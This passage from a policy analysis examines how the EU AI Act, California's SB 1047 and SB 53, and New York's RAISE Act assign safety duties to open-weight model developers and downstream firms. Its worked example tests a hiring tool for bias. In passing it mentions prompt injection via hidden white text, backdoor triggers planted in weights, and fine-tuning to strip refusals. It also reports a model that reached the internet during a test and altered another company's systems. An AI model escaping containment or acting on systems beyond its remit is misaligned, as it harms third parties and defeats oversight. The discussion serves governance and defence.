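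If a provider fails to notify the Commission when required, the Commission can itself designate the model and fine the provider. The safety duties then apply from the day the model met the condition, so the provider would already be in breach of any it had ignored. Collecting a fine from a company with no office or assets in the EU would be harder. The Commission could press such a company to stop offering its model in Europe, but European firms that already have the weights could keep using them. The Commission can enforce the rules much more easily against Mistral, which has its headquarters and data centres in the EU.

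### Risk, size and fixed costs

The case for ignoring a company's size is that an attack on a hospital does the same harm however many people work for the company that trained the attacker's model. Size is also a poor guide to danger, because a few hundred people can now train a model that competes with those of much larger companies. The Code mostly follows this view by matching the depth of an assessment to the model's risk and giving small companies relief mainly on paperwork.

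The opposing argument is that safety testing has large fixed costs, which take up a larger share of a smaller company's budget. The Code includes no estimate of compliance costs, but a rough comparison is possible. At $3 an hour for each chip, two months of training on 3,800 chips would cost about $16 million. A worst-case study with a computing budget of $1 million would add about 6% to that. For a competitor that spent $1 billion on training, the same study would add 0.1%. Salaries for testers and risk managers would widen the gap, as would repeating the work for each new model.

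This is a good reason to reduce the cost of testing for smaller companies, but not to let them skip it. Even 6% is affordable for a company that can pay for the training run, and a company that can't afford to test whether its model helps people attack hospitals shouldn't publish the weights. Samwald and colleagues encourage companies to share test methods and infrastructure, which would spread the fixed cost over many models. The AI Office could do more by offering to run standard biology and cyber tests for smaller providers before release, though it would need more staff or outside contractors.

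## A small firm that builds a hiring tool on an open model

Mistral's duties depend on what its model can do. Many small companies build a product on a model that someone else has published instead of training one as large as Mistral's. They are then subject to the AI Act's rules for AI systems, which depend mainly on what the product is for.

In this invented example, a company in Porto has 20 staff and a turnover of €2 million a year. It downloads an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters under the Apache 2.0 licence and fine-tunes it on 30,000 past job applications, each marked with whether the applicant got an interview. It runs the fine-tuned model on rented servers and sells employers access to a tool that scores and ranks their applicants.

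### Why the tool is high-risk

Annex III of the Act lists evaluating job applicants among the uses that make a system high-risk. The firm is the system's provider because it developed the tool and sells it under its own name. Its fine-tuning is far below the one-third threshold for becoming the model's provider, but that does not change its duties for the system.

Article 6(3) exempts some listed systems that perform preparatory tasks, but never a system that profiles people, according to the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Profiling means using personal data to evaluate someone automatically, for instance to predict their performance at work. A tool that ranks applicants does this, so the firm could not rely on the exemption by arguing that recruiters make the decisions and the tool only prepares them.

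Publishing the tool as open source wouldn't help either. Article 2(12) excludes AI systems released under free and open-source licences, unless someone places them on the market or puts them into service as high-risk systems. The base model's Apache licence is even less relevant, because the exclusion applies to systems, not models.

### What the firm and the employer must do

The firm has to meet these requirements before it sells the tool:

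| Requirement | What the firm must do | Effect of using an open base model |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Art. 9) | Identify and reduce risks to applicants throughout the tool's life | The firm may not know which risks the model's developer found |
| Data governance (Art. 10) | Use relevant, representative data and examine them for bias | It can check its 30,000 applications, but not the original training data |
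| Technical documentation (Art. 11) | Describe the design, data and tests, and keep the record for ten years | It depends on public information about the base model |
| Logging (Arts. 12 and 19) | Record events automatically and keep the logs for at least six months | None |
| Human oversight (Art. 14) | Let recruiters understand and override the scores, and warn them against over-reliance | Little |
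| Accuracy and security (Art. 15) | Test and declare the tool's accuracy, and protect it from manipulation | Someone may have tampered with the weights before the firm downloaded them |
| Conformity assessment (Art. 43) | Check its own compliance, sign a declaration, add the CE mark and register the tool | Gaps in the other evidence carry over |

The firm also needs a quality management system, meaning written procedures for tasks such as testing, handling changes and reporting incidents. After the sale, it must monitor the tool and correct, disable or withdraw it if it doesn't comply. The firm can manage this because the tool runs on servers it controls.

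The firm assesses its own conformity. In the final text of the 2026 amendments, the Council of the EU (2026) notes that among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems currently involve outside assessment bodies. Self-assessment saves money, but if the firm misunderstands a requirement, perhaps nobody will tell it.

An employer that uses the tool is its deployer. Article 26 requires the employer to follow the firm's instructions and assign oversight to people with the training and authority to overrule the tool. The employer must monitor the tool and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If the employer has reason to think the tool poses a risk, it must stop using the tool and inform the firm and the authorities. It must also tell applicants that it is using the tool on them. Before using the tool on its own staff, for instance when they apply for promotion, the employer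 must inform them and their representatives.

The firm can find some problems much more easily than the employer can. A company that hires ten people a year has too few cases to notice that the tool slightly favours men, but the firm could see the pattern across all its customers. The firm would need its customers' permission and a lawful way to use the data. The amended Act lets providers process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, under strict safeguards where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias.

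### How someone else becomes the provider

Article 25 transfers the provider's duties to another party in three situations:

- A recruitment agency sells the tool under its own brand, unless its contract with the firm allocates the duties differently.
- An employer substantially modifies the tool, for instance by making it rate current staff for promotion.
- An employer takes a system that was not high-risk, such as a general chatbot, and turns it into a tool for ranking applicants.

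Companies could easily do the last of these by accident. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) describes a company that gives all its employees a general AI assistant. Some HR staff start using it to summarise CVs and compare candidates, although they still rank the candidates themselves. It is unclear whether this makes the company the provider of a high-risk system.

When another company takes over the role of provider, the original provider must give it adequate documentation, disclose known limitations and failures, and allow technical access for testing. The maker of a general chatbot can avoid these duties by clearly specifying that customers must not turn it into a high-risk system. The firm in Porto can't avoid them this way because its tool is already high-risk.

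### What the base model's developer owes the firm

Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system and the company that supplies a part of it to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs. The 2026 amendments added AI models to the list of parts. Suppliers of open-source tools and components are exempt, but the exemption does not cover general-purpose models.

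If the base model is general-purpose, its developer apparently must make a written agreement with the firm. Yet if the model is open source, Article 53(2) exempts the developer from writing the information document for system builders. The two provisions are hard to reconcile. The developer doesn't know the firm exists and has no duty under the Apache licence to provide information or help.

Publishing a file for anyone to download probably counts as supplying it to each firm that uses it, though one could argue otherwise. If it didn't, it would have made little sense for lawmakers to deny open general-purpose models the exemption that other open components get. The amendments also make breaches of Article 25(4) punishable by fines. Since both parties have to make the written agreement, an authority could in theory hold the firm responsible too if there isn't one. The AI Office could fix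 this by accepting a standard public statement from the developer as the agreement.

The data rules create a similar problem. The Act defines training data as data used to fit a system's learnable parameters, and most of the tool's parameter values come from the base model's original training. Read literally, Article 10 would require the firm to examine trillions of words it has never seen. Under a more workable reading, the firm must check the data it adds and test the finished tool for bias from any source, but it is unclear from the text which reading is correct.

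For now, the firm's best option is to choose a well-documented base model, such as Apertus.

#### What the firm can test for itself

The firm can test the tool's behaviour without knowing anything about how the model was trained. Suppose the firm takes 2,000 CVs and makes two versions of each, identical except that one has a man's name and the other a woman's. In 60 pairs the tool shortlists only the man, and in 20 only the woman. In the other pairs, both versions get the same result.

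If names made no difference, the 80 pairs with different results should split roughly 40 to 40. A split at least as uneven as 60 to 20 would happen by chance less than once in 10,000 tests. The firm has therefore found a bias, although the overall shortlisting rates differ by only

(60 − 20) / 2,000 = 2 percentage points

The firm should run the same test on the base model before fine-tuning. If the bias is already there, it comes from the original training. If it appears only afterward, the 30,000 past applications are the likely cause, since employers who favoured men would have left that pattern in the data.

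The firm can also check whether the order of the CVs changes the ranking, and whether applicants can raise their score by hiding instructions in white text. It can compare the tool's scores with those of several experienced recruiters.

Tests that only change names won't reveal that the tool marks people down for career breaks, which affect more women than men, unless the firm tests for that separately. The firm also can't rule out a hidden trigger that someone planted in the weights. Article 9 of the Act makes some allowance for these limits because it covers only risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or adequate information. But the choice of base model is part of the design, so the firm could not excuse a bias that it found and could have avoided by using a different model.

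### Later dates and lighter rules

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026). It postponed the duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems listed in Annex III, which include hiring tools. The duties start on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

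Under the amended Article 111, set out in the Council of the EU's *Outcome of the European Parliament's first reading* (2026), a system already on the market when the duties take effect must meet them only once its design changes significantly. If the firm starts selling in March 2027, it could keep selling the same version after December without meeting them. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

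This spares companies from rebuilding products that work, but it also rewards the firm for launching early and then leaving the design alone. If the early version is biased, fixing it thoroughly could make all the duties apply, while doing nothing would not. The firm would still be subject to discrimination and data protection law.

The Omnibus also makes compliance easier for small companies:

| Relief | Who can use it | Limitation |
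|---|---|---|
| Simplified technical documentation | SMEs and small mid-caps | The Commission has to provide a form, with no deadline |
| Simplified quality management | SMEs without partner or linked companies | A 25% stake held by a larger software company would normally rule it out |
| Regulatory sandboxes, where companies test products under an authority's supervision | Companies that an authority admits | Each country needs access to one only by 2 August 2027 |
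| Lower maximum fines | SMEs and small mid-caps | The firm can still be ordered to withdraw the tool |

The sandbox may be the most useful of these changes for the firm, because the firm could find out before launch whether an authority accepts its evidence about the base model. The other changes mostly reduce paperwork. The firm still has to meet the same standards for bias, accuracy and oversight.

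The limit on fines is generous. For most breaches of the high-risk duties, the maximum for a small company is €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is lower:

0.03 × €2,000,000 = €60,000

As the provider of a general-purpose model, it would face a maximum of €15 million.

#### Costs and missing standards

The best-known cost estimates are from 2021, when the Commission proposed the Act. The Commission expected the requirements to cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for checking compliance. It estimated that human oversight would cost a company using such a system €5,000 to €8,000 a year.

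The supporting study, led by the think tank CEPS, estimated a much higher cost for companies that have no quality management system. They would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and about €71,000 a year to maintain it. Set-up alone would cost the firm in Porto 10% to 17% of a year's turnover. These estimates predate both the final Act and most products built on language models, so they are only a rough guide. The simplified system should cost less, but how much less depends on the Commission's guidelines.

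Technical standards would make the work more predictable. A company that follows an officially recognised European standard can presume it meets the requirements the standard covers. The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC released a draft standard on quality management for comment in October 2025, but lawmakers still cited late standards as a reason for the postponement in July 2026. Without standards, the firm has to decide for itself how much testing is enough and defend its choice later.

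### Retraining the tool or replacing the base model

When the firm updates the tool, it may have to repeat the conformity assessment. It must do so after a substantial modification, which Article 3(23) of the EU AI Act defines as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the tool's intended purpose.

Schnurr applies this to a hiring tool much like the invented one. An employer starts using it to evaluate existing staff for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and adds a feature that analyses video recordings. This is probably a substantial modification. Schnurr leaves several smaller changes open, including routine retraining, a new cut-off score and a new base model. The definition suggests the following answers for the firm in Porto:

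| Change | Substantial modification? |
|---|---|
| Retraining on recent applications, within limits set in the original assessment | Probably not |
| Retraining that unexpectedly makes the tool less accurate for older applicants | Probably |
| An employer changes the scoring weights in the settings | Probably not, if the firm tested that range |
| A new base model | Probably, unless the firm planned and assessed the replacement |

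Replacing the base model is the most serious of these because almost all the firm's evidence about accuracy and bias concerns the old one. The firm may know even less about the new model's training. But Schnurr points to the EU's guide to product rules, which lets companies reuse tests and documents for anything the change doesn't affect. The login system and the logs might not change, but the firm would need to repeat the test with the 2,000 pairs of CVs.

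The firm can avoid repeated assessments by planning changes in advance. For example, it could commit to retraining every three months and releasing a new version only if it passes a fixed set of tests. Schnurr notes that providers can choose how broadly to define the original assessment. But a plan that allowed any future base model would defeat the purpose of assessing the tool.

Small changes can also add up. If the plan lets accuracy fall by one percentage point at each retraining, 12 retrainings over three years could lower it by 12 points without any single change being substantial. Schnurr suggests that the AI Office consider periodic checks for this drift. The firm could prevent it more simply by comparing each new version with the one it originally assessed.

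Schnurr generally wants the rule to exclude routine updates, so that companies are not afraid to improve their products. CERRE, the think tank that published the paper, received support or input for the series from companies including Apple and Microsoft, which would benefit from a narrow rule. The argument is still sound for small firms, because a firm that must repeat a full assessment after every correction may delay fixing a bias.

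### Who pays when the tool causes harm

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, so it will cover the tool almost a year before the high-risk duties start. It treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence and can presume a defect when the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove one.

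A rejected applicant would rarely benefit from the directive, which covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and loss of private data. Under its recitals, discrimination and purely financial loss do not give rise to liability on their own. An applicant turned down because of a biased ranking would normally sue the employer under discrimination law, and the employer might then try to recover any damages from the firm under their contract. The Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive that would have made some claims over biased hiring tools easier to prove, but abandoned it in 2025.

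The directive matters more if the firm uses the same base model in another product. Suppose it also sells an app that advises people on exercise after surgery, and bad advice injures a user. The firm is liable as the app's manufacturer, even if the defect comes from the base model. Whether anyone else is liable depends on where the defect arose and how the developer supplied the model.

| Source of the defect | Who is liable to the user | Can the firm recover the money? |
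|---|---|---|
| The firm's fine-tuning or app design | The firm | Not from the model's developer |
| A base model supplied commercially | The firm and the model's developer, each for the full amount | Possibly, depending on national law and the contract |
| An open-source base model supplied outside any commercial activity | The firm | No |

The last row reflects the directive's exclusion for free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. The exclusion protects volunteers, who could not afford to insure every use of something they gave away. As under the AI Act, a free download can still be commercial, for example if a company publishes a model to attract customers to its paid services.

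Even if the developer is commercial, the firm might end up paying all the damages. A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect, so a developer that warned against medical use could argue that its general-purpose model was not defective. The firm would have to separate the effects of the original training from those of its own fine-tuning, with little information about the original training. The Apache licence's disclaimer of liability can't reduce the injured user's rights, but it may weaken the firm's claim against the developer.

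The firm also remains liable for defects that its own updates introduce after the sale. If it replaces the base model to make the app cheaper to run, and the new model gives worse advice, the firm can't defend itself by showing that the original version was safe.

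## California's SB 1047 and SB 53

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have made a model's original developer responsible for some versions made by other people. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. A year later he signed SB 53, a narrower transparency law with no rules on such versions.

### SB 1047's thresholds

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered a model if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. The compute figure is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. At $3 an hour for a chip that averages 7.5 × 10^14 operations per second, as in the estimate for Mistral Large 4, a dollar buys about 9 × 10^17 operations, so reaching the compute threshold costs

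10^26 / (9 × 10^17) ≈ $111 million

At these prices, SB 1047's compute and cost conditions nearly coincide. If prices halved, a developer would need to use about 1.8 × 10^26 operations to spend $100 million. The cost condition would therefore have kept small companies outside the bill's scope however cheap computing became.

Under SB 1047, a company that fine-tuned a covered model would have become the developer of a new one if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million. At the same prices, that much compute costs about $33 million. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, just enough to reach the first threshold, 3 × 10^25 is 30% of the original compute, which is close to the EU's one third. For a model trained with 10^27 operations it is only 3%, so a company fine-tuning that model would have become a developer well before it reached the EU's threshold.

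An earlier version of the bill instead set the threshold at a quarter of the original model's compute. Zvi Mowshowitz's *SB 1047 Is Weakened* quotes an accompanying clause that required developers who let others fine-tune a model to give them enough information to tell whether they had reached it. A similar rule could help those who modify models in the EU. California's legislators replaced the fraction with a fixed number, which anyone can check without the original developer's help.

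### Responsibility for other people's versions

Below the takeover point, the original developer still had to take reasonable care that neither its model nor the derivatives caused or materially enabled "critical harm". This meant mass casualties from weapons such as biological ones. It also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from either cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or a model committing serious crimes with little human oversight. The developer could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. It also had to publish a safety protocol, hire an outside auditor every year from 2026 and report safety incidents within 72 hours.

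SB 1047 would have required a developer's safety protocol to explain how the developer tested for the risks of later modifications, which the bill defined to include fine-tuning and the removal of safeguards. A company that published its weights would have needed something like the worst-case study OpenAI later did for gpt-oss. The original bill already counted a dangerous capability even if it would appear only after fine-tuning, according to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee.

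SB 1047's final definition of a derivative seems to contain a drafting error. It includes copies fine-tuned with up to 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of more than $10 million, so on a literal reading, a copy fine-tuned for $500 to remove its refusals is not a derivative. The developer would still have had to test for that kind of change, but a court might have had to decide whether the duty of care also covered it.

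SB 1047 would also have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", stopping the training and operation of a model and its derivatives. This applied only to copies the developer controlled, which would have included every copy of a closed model but only those on the developer's own servers for an open-weight model.

### Objections and replies

Open-source developers objected strongly to the shutdown duty, because a developer could not publish its weights and still guarantee a complete shutdown. The bill's sponsors, led by state senator Scott Wiener, responded by limiting the duty to copies under the developer's control. This answered the objection but made the duty useless against the copies that are hardest to supervise.

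The developers also argued that they could not foresee how strangers would use a model and should not be held responsible for it. Supporters replied that the bill asked only for reasonable care, the ordinary standard in negligence law. Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* stresses that no developer had to prove anything or prevent every harm. But people routinely modify open models to stop them refusing requests, so a careful developer would have had to assume that someone would do it. This hardly matters for a weak model, but it might have ruled out publishing a very capable one. Supporters could regard that as the purpose of the bill and opponents as a ban on the best open models, and I doubt any amendment would have satisfied both.

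Small companies worried that SB 1047 would burden them. Mowshowitz answers that the bill did not apply to anyone who spent less than $100 million on training or $10 million on fine-tuning, apart from some whistleblower protections and rules for operators of very large computing clusters. That is right about direct duties, but a start-up that depended on a large company's free model could still have been hurt if the bill had led that company to stop publishing its models.

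The law firm Pillsbury saw the bill as part of a broader dispute over whether to regulate models and their developers or the applications people build with them. Rules for applications work well for a hiring tool, which has a known seller and known customers, but they do little to stop a criminal who runs an altered model at home. Hacking a hospital is already illegal, and such a criminal will not file the required paperwork.

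In his veto message, Newsom objected that SB 1047 applied only to the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. Experts then wrote a report on frontier AI for the governor. According to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, the experts emphasised transparency and reporting, and Wiener worked their findings into SB 53.

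### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", who train a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. It sets no minimum training cost, so it will cover more companies as computing prices fall. The law also defines a second tier of "large" frontier developers, whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

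| Duty | Smaller frontier developers | Large frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency report on each new model | Basic facts such as release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions | The same, plus summaries of risk assessments and of outside evaluators' involvement |
| Safety framework | None | Publish one, follow it and review it every year |
| Critical safety incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The same |
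| Risks from the company's own use of its models | None | Send the state a summary, normally every three months |
| Public statements | Nothing materially false about catastrophic risk | The same, and nothing materially false about following the framework |
| Whistleblowers | No retaliation | The same, plus an anonymous reporting channel |
| Civil penalty | None | Up to $1 million per violation |

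The limits on enforcement in the last row weaken the other duties in the middle column. A smaller developer that does not publish its transparency report breaks the law but faces no civil penalty under it. An employee who suffers retaliation can still sue.

Most of these duties suit open-weight developers, who can finish the reports before release. Publishing weights counts as deploying the model, and the framework needs to cover the security of weights only until they are released. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) points out that the transparency reports are public, whereas comparable information in the EU goes to regulators. Public reports may help companies that build on an open model, although the basic report contains much less than a decent model card.

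Incident reporting rules can miss serious misuse of open models. If a gang used an altered open model to break into a hospital's computers, the developer would probably have nothing to report. Altering the weights is not "unauthorized" if the licence allows it. The harm counts as catastrophic only if a single incident contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, and a cyberattack qualifies only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight.

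The law is stricter about comparisons with rival models. A developer can disregard the risk from information its model provides only if people can also find that information in a source other than a general-purpose AI model. It therefore can't dismiss a danger just because another open model gives the same answers, even though a marginal-risk argument would allow this.

#### Whose compute counts

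The 10^26 figure counts compute from the original training run and from any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies, so a laboratory can't avoid the threshold by splitting training into stages.

SB 53 is less clear about a company that fine-tunes someone else's model. The finished model's total training compute may exceed 10^26 operations, but the law defines a frontier developer as a person who "has used, or intends to use" that much compute to train it. The natural reading is that the company must use that much compute itself. Otherwise, a hobbyist who spent $50 fine-tuning a frontier model would become a frontier developer, which is hard to reconcile with the legislature's stated aim of not burdening smaller companies behind the frontier.

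### Three developers under both texts

The three developers in this example are hypothetical. A start-up spends $500,000 fine-tuning an open model that took 3 × 10^26 operations to train. A mid-sized laboratory with $80 million in annual revenue spends about $220 million training a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, then publishes the weights. A company with $50 billion in revenue publishes a model trained with 5 × 10^26 operations.

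| Developer | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Start-up | No duties | No duties |
| Mid-sized laboratory | All duties, including audits and tests for later modifications | Short transparency report, incident reports, truthful statements and whistleblower protection |
| Large company | All duties, with shutdown limited to its own copies | All duties, including a framework and risk summaries |

Neither bill covers the start-up, but SB 1047 left at least some responsibility for modified versions with the company that trained the base model. Under SB 53, the start-up could remove the model's refusals and publish the result, and nobody would have a duty to assess the new version.

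The mid-sized laboratory gains most from the change. Under SB 1047 it would have had the same duties as the large company, and it could have been fined up to 10% of the cost of its training compute, or $22 million, for a first violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. Under SB 53 it can release the same weights if it publishes a page of basic facts, and it doesn't need to include a risk assessment.

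The large company remains covered, but its main duty has changed. SB 1047 would have forbidden it to release a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm. SB 53 requires it to publish how it decides whether to release a model, and then to follow its own rules. A company with lax rules can comply by publishing and following them, though customers and the press may criticize them.

### New York's RAISE Act

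New York started from a position between the two California texts. The version that the New York State Legislature passed in 2025 defined a large developer as one that had spent over $100 million on computing for frontier models, regardless of revenue. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that this version also covered models distilled from a frontier model.

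Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments on 27 March 2026 that replaced most of this with California's definitions. The final text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), uses the same thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue, and drops the distillation rule. A small developer's distilled model can therefore be very capable and still fall outside the Act.

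The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and differs from SB 53 in a few ways. Frontier developers must report incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days. Universities in the state are exempt when they do academic research. Large developers must register and help fund the office that supervises them, and they face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. They may also argue that someone else was responsible for a harm, which could help a company whose published model was altered by an outsider. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the state's financial regulator has broad power to write further rules, so the duties may grow.

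### Attempts to override state law

Federal officials have tried for a year to override state AI laws, but no federal statute has yet been passed to do so. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) lists a December 2025 executive order that created a task force to sue states, a White House legislative framework in March, and a proposed policy statement from the Federal Trade Commission in July. The privacy group EPIC argues that neither the president nor the commission can cancel a state's law.

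Congress could override state AI laws such as SB 53, but it hasn't. In June, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported on a House draft that would do so. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), that bill's language could cover all three state laws on frontier developers, including Illinois's. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) described a Senate draft that would also override state laws but impose a duty of care on AI companies. By mid-September, 11 AI bills had passed committee and none had reached the House floor, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

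The most detailed proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations but defines a large developer as one that has taken in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI over the previous three years. If the mid-sized laboratory had spent $1.2 billion of its investors' money in that time, it would count as a large developer and need a safety framework and an annual audit. Releasing a model's weights could also count as a "substantial modification" under the bill, which would require a new report even if the model was already available online.

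The federal bill would let officials raise its thresholds but not lower them. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), it would also bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, audits or incident reports. If a small company then published a dangerous model trained with 10^25 operations, neither the federal regulator nor California could extend these duties to it without a new act of Congress. In November Representative Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two authors, called for a version that would preserve state laws that are more protective. Democrats take control of the House in January, which improves that version's chances.

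### Federal review and the White House accord

The federal government also reviews some models before release, under an executive order of 2 June 2026. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026) describes a voluntary scheme in which developers give officials access for up to 30 days. Models qualify based on their cyber capabilities, but the threshold is secret.

American open-weight models are exempt from the White House's AI vetting for now, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) and other news reports in August. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) added that officials might review open models later if their capabilities jump. Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026) reported that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview given to big companies. A small developer may therefore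 not know what would end its exemption.

The exemption spares small developers a delay, and the best open models are Chinese and so outside the scheme anyway. In principle, though, it exempts the wrong models, because a review before release would be more useful for an open model than for a closed one. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic take two models offline, which worked because Anthropic ran them on its own servers. Officials could not do the same to published weights.

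The White House accord of 29 September doesn't fill this gap. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) lists six companies that have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Some of them publish weights, so the accord covers some open-weight developers, but only very large ones. The list doesn't include Thinking Machines or any other small developer.

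### What the size thresholds miss

The usual argument for a revenue threshold is that small companies can't afford the work. This is even less convincing at 10^26 operations than it was for Mistral, because a $1 million worst-case study would add less than 0.5% to the mid-sized laboratory's training cost. Revenue is easy to check, and a company with little of it may reasonably want to avoid quarterly summaries and registration fees, but low revenue is a poor reason to skip a risk assessment before publishing weights that can't be recalled.

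The argument for SB 53's revenue threshold will get stronger as computing becomes cheaper. If training with 10^26 operations cost $5 million, the law would cover many small companies, and the threshold would spare them a real burden.

For open models, though, the compute threshold currently excludes far more than the revenue threshold does. The estimates made earlier for four models built or released in the open, or based on open weights, are all well below it:

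| Model | Estimated training compute | Share of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 6.0 × 10^24 | 6% |
| Apertus 1.5 (larger version) | 7.1 × 10^24 | 7% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 15% |
| Composer 2.5 | 4.0 × 10^25 | 40% |

The EU's full safety duties probably apply to Large 4, but SB 53 and the RAISE Act would impose none. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 would also fall outside both state laws, despite its hacking skill, if training it took a similar amount of compute.

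SB 53 includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that more legislation may then be needed. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the law's definitions, but it cannot change them itself. The European Commission can designate a capable model that falls below its compute threshold. To cover such a model, California would have to pass another law, probably after people had already downloaded the weights.

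## Proposals for who should answer for a model's alignment

SB 53 dropped SB 1047's rule making the original developer responsible for modified versions of its model, and did not assign that responsibility to anyone else. Writers on AI policy have proposed four parties who could be responsible: the original developer, the party that modifies the model, the platform or cloud company that supplies it, and the deployer.

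Few proposals assign all the work to one party. *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2024), from the non-profit Partnership on AI, recommends spreading it across model developers, adapters, hosting services and application developers. The proposals differ on who should do the most, and who should act when the others don't.

Answering for a model can mean testing it and reducing its risks before anyone is hurt, or paying damages afterward. A party may be well placed to do only one of these. For example, an anonymous hobbyist who fine-tunes a model could test it cheaply, but a victim would struggle to find that person, let alone collect damages.

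In the joint framework from Concordia AI and Z.ai, Tse and colleagues write that it is "not yet settled who bears responsibility" when someone modifies an open-weight model for harmful purposes after release. That describes the law accurately, but it is also convenient for Z.ai, which released GLM-5.3 with safeguards that outsiders easily bypassed.

### The original developer

Only the original developer chooses the data for a model's main training run, and filtering that data is the most durable safeguard found so far. It is also the only party that can decide not to publish the model. In the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, published in August 2025, technical staff picked out two techniques as especially important: curating the training data and full-access audits, in which testers can retrain the model as well as question it.

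Doing this work once is also cheaper. If 1,000 companies fine-tune the same model and each must repeat a $1 million worst-case study, together they spend $1 billion to learn mostly the same thing.

Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, opposes any exemption for open models. His *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026) criticises the White House for leaving them out of its voluntary safety review. His main example is Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1. An outside tester's mistake let the model onto the internet during a cybersecurity test, and it altered another company's internal systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. MacCarthy sees no reason why a decision to publish should excuse Meta from checking whether the new version would do the same.

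Critics of this position point out that an open developer cannot see or undo what others do to its model. A closed provider facing a lawsuit can at least cut off the customer who caused the harm. The Stanford policy brief *Governing Open Foundation Models* (2023) warned that liability for downstream harm would probably hurt open developers disproportionately.

A developer can't easily protect itself with a licence either. Open-source licences rely on copyright, which requires a human author, and Chae and colleagues think model weights probably don't qualify. A developer that sues someone for breaking its licence terms may therefore have no right to enforce.

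MacCarthy answers that people can also strip safeguards from closed models, for instance by fine-tuning them, and that nobody takes this as a reason to leave the safeguards out. The argument holds for accidents and ordinary users, but not for a criminal who wants to remove the safeguards.

A better answer is to limit the duty to what the developer can foresee. The developer would not need to monitor later changes if it had tested the kinds people are likely to make and left a safety margin for those it missed. But it would then be responsible only for making a careful forecast, so someone else would still have to deal with problems it didn't predict.

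The public could also share the cost. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, wants the US government to promise tens of billions of dollars to American laboratories whose open models meet set standards for performance and safety. This would reward safety work that open developers can't easily charge for. But the government would pay only on delivery, so a small company would have to find the money for training and testing first.

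### The modifier

A company that fine-tunes a model chooses the new data and is the first to have the changed version. It can compare the model's behaviour before and after fine-tuning for a few dollars, while the original developer would have to predict thousands of possible changes.

Modifiers can also make a model more capable than the one its developer tested. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) cites research on improvements made after the main training, such as teaching a model to use a web browser. Most of these improvements raised test scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. The fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

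If the law ignored those who modify models, a laboratory barred from training on certain data could also evade the ban by setting up a subsidiary to fine-tune the finished model on that data.

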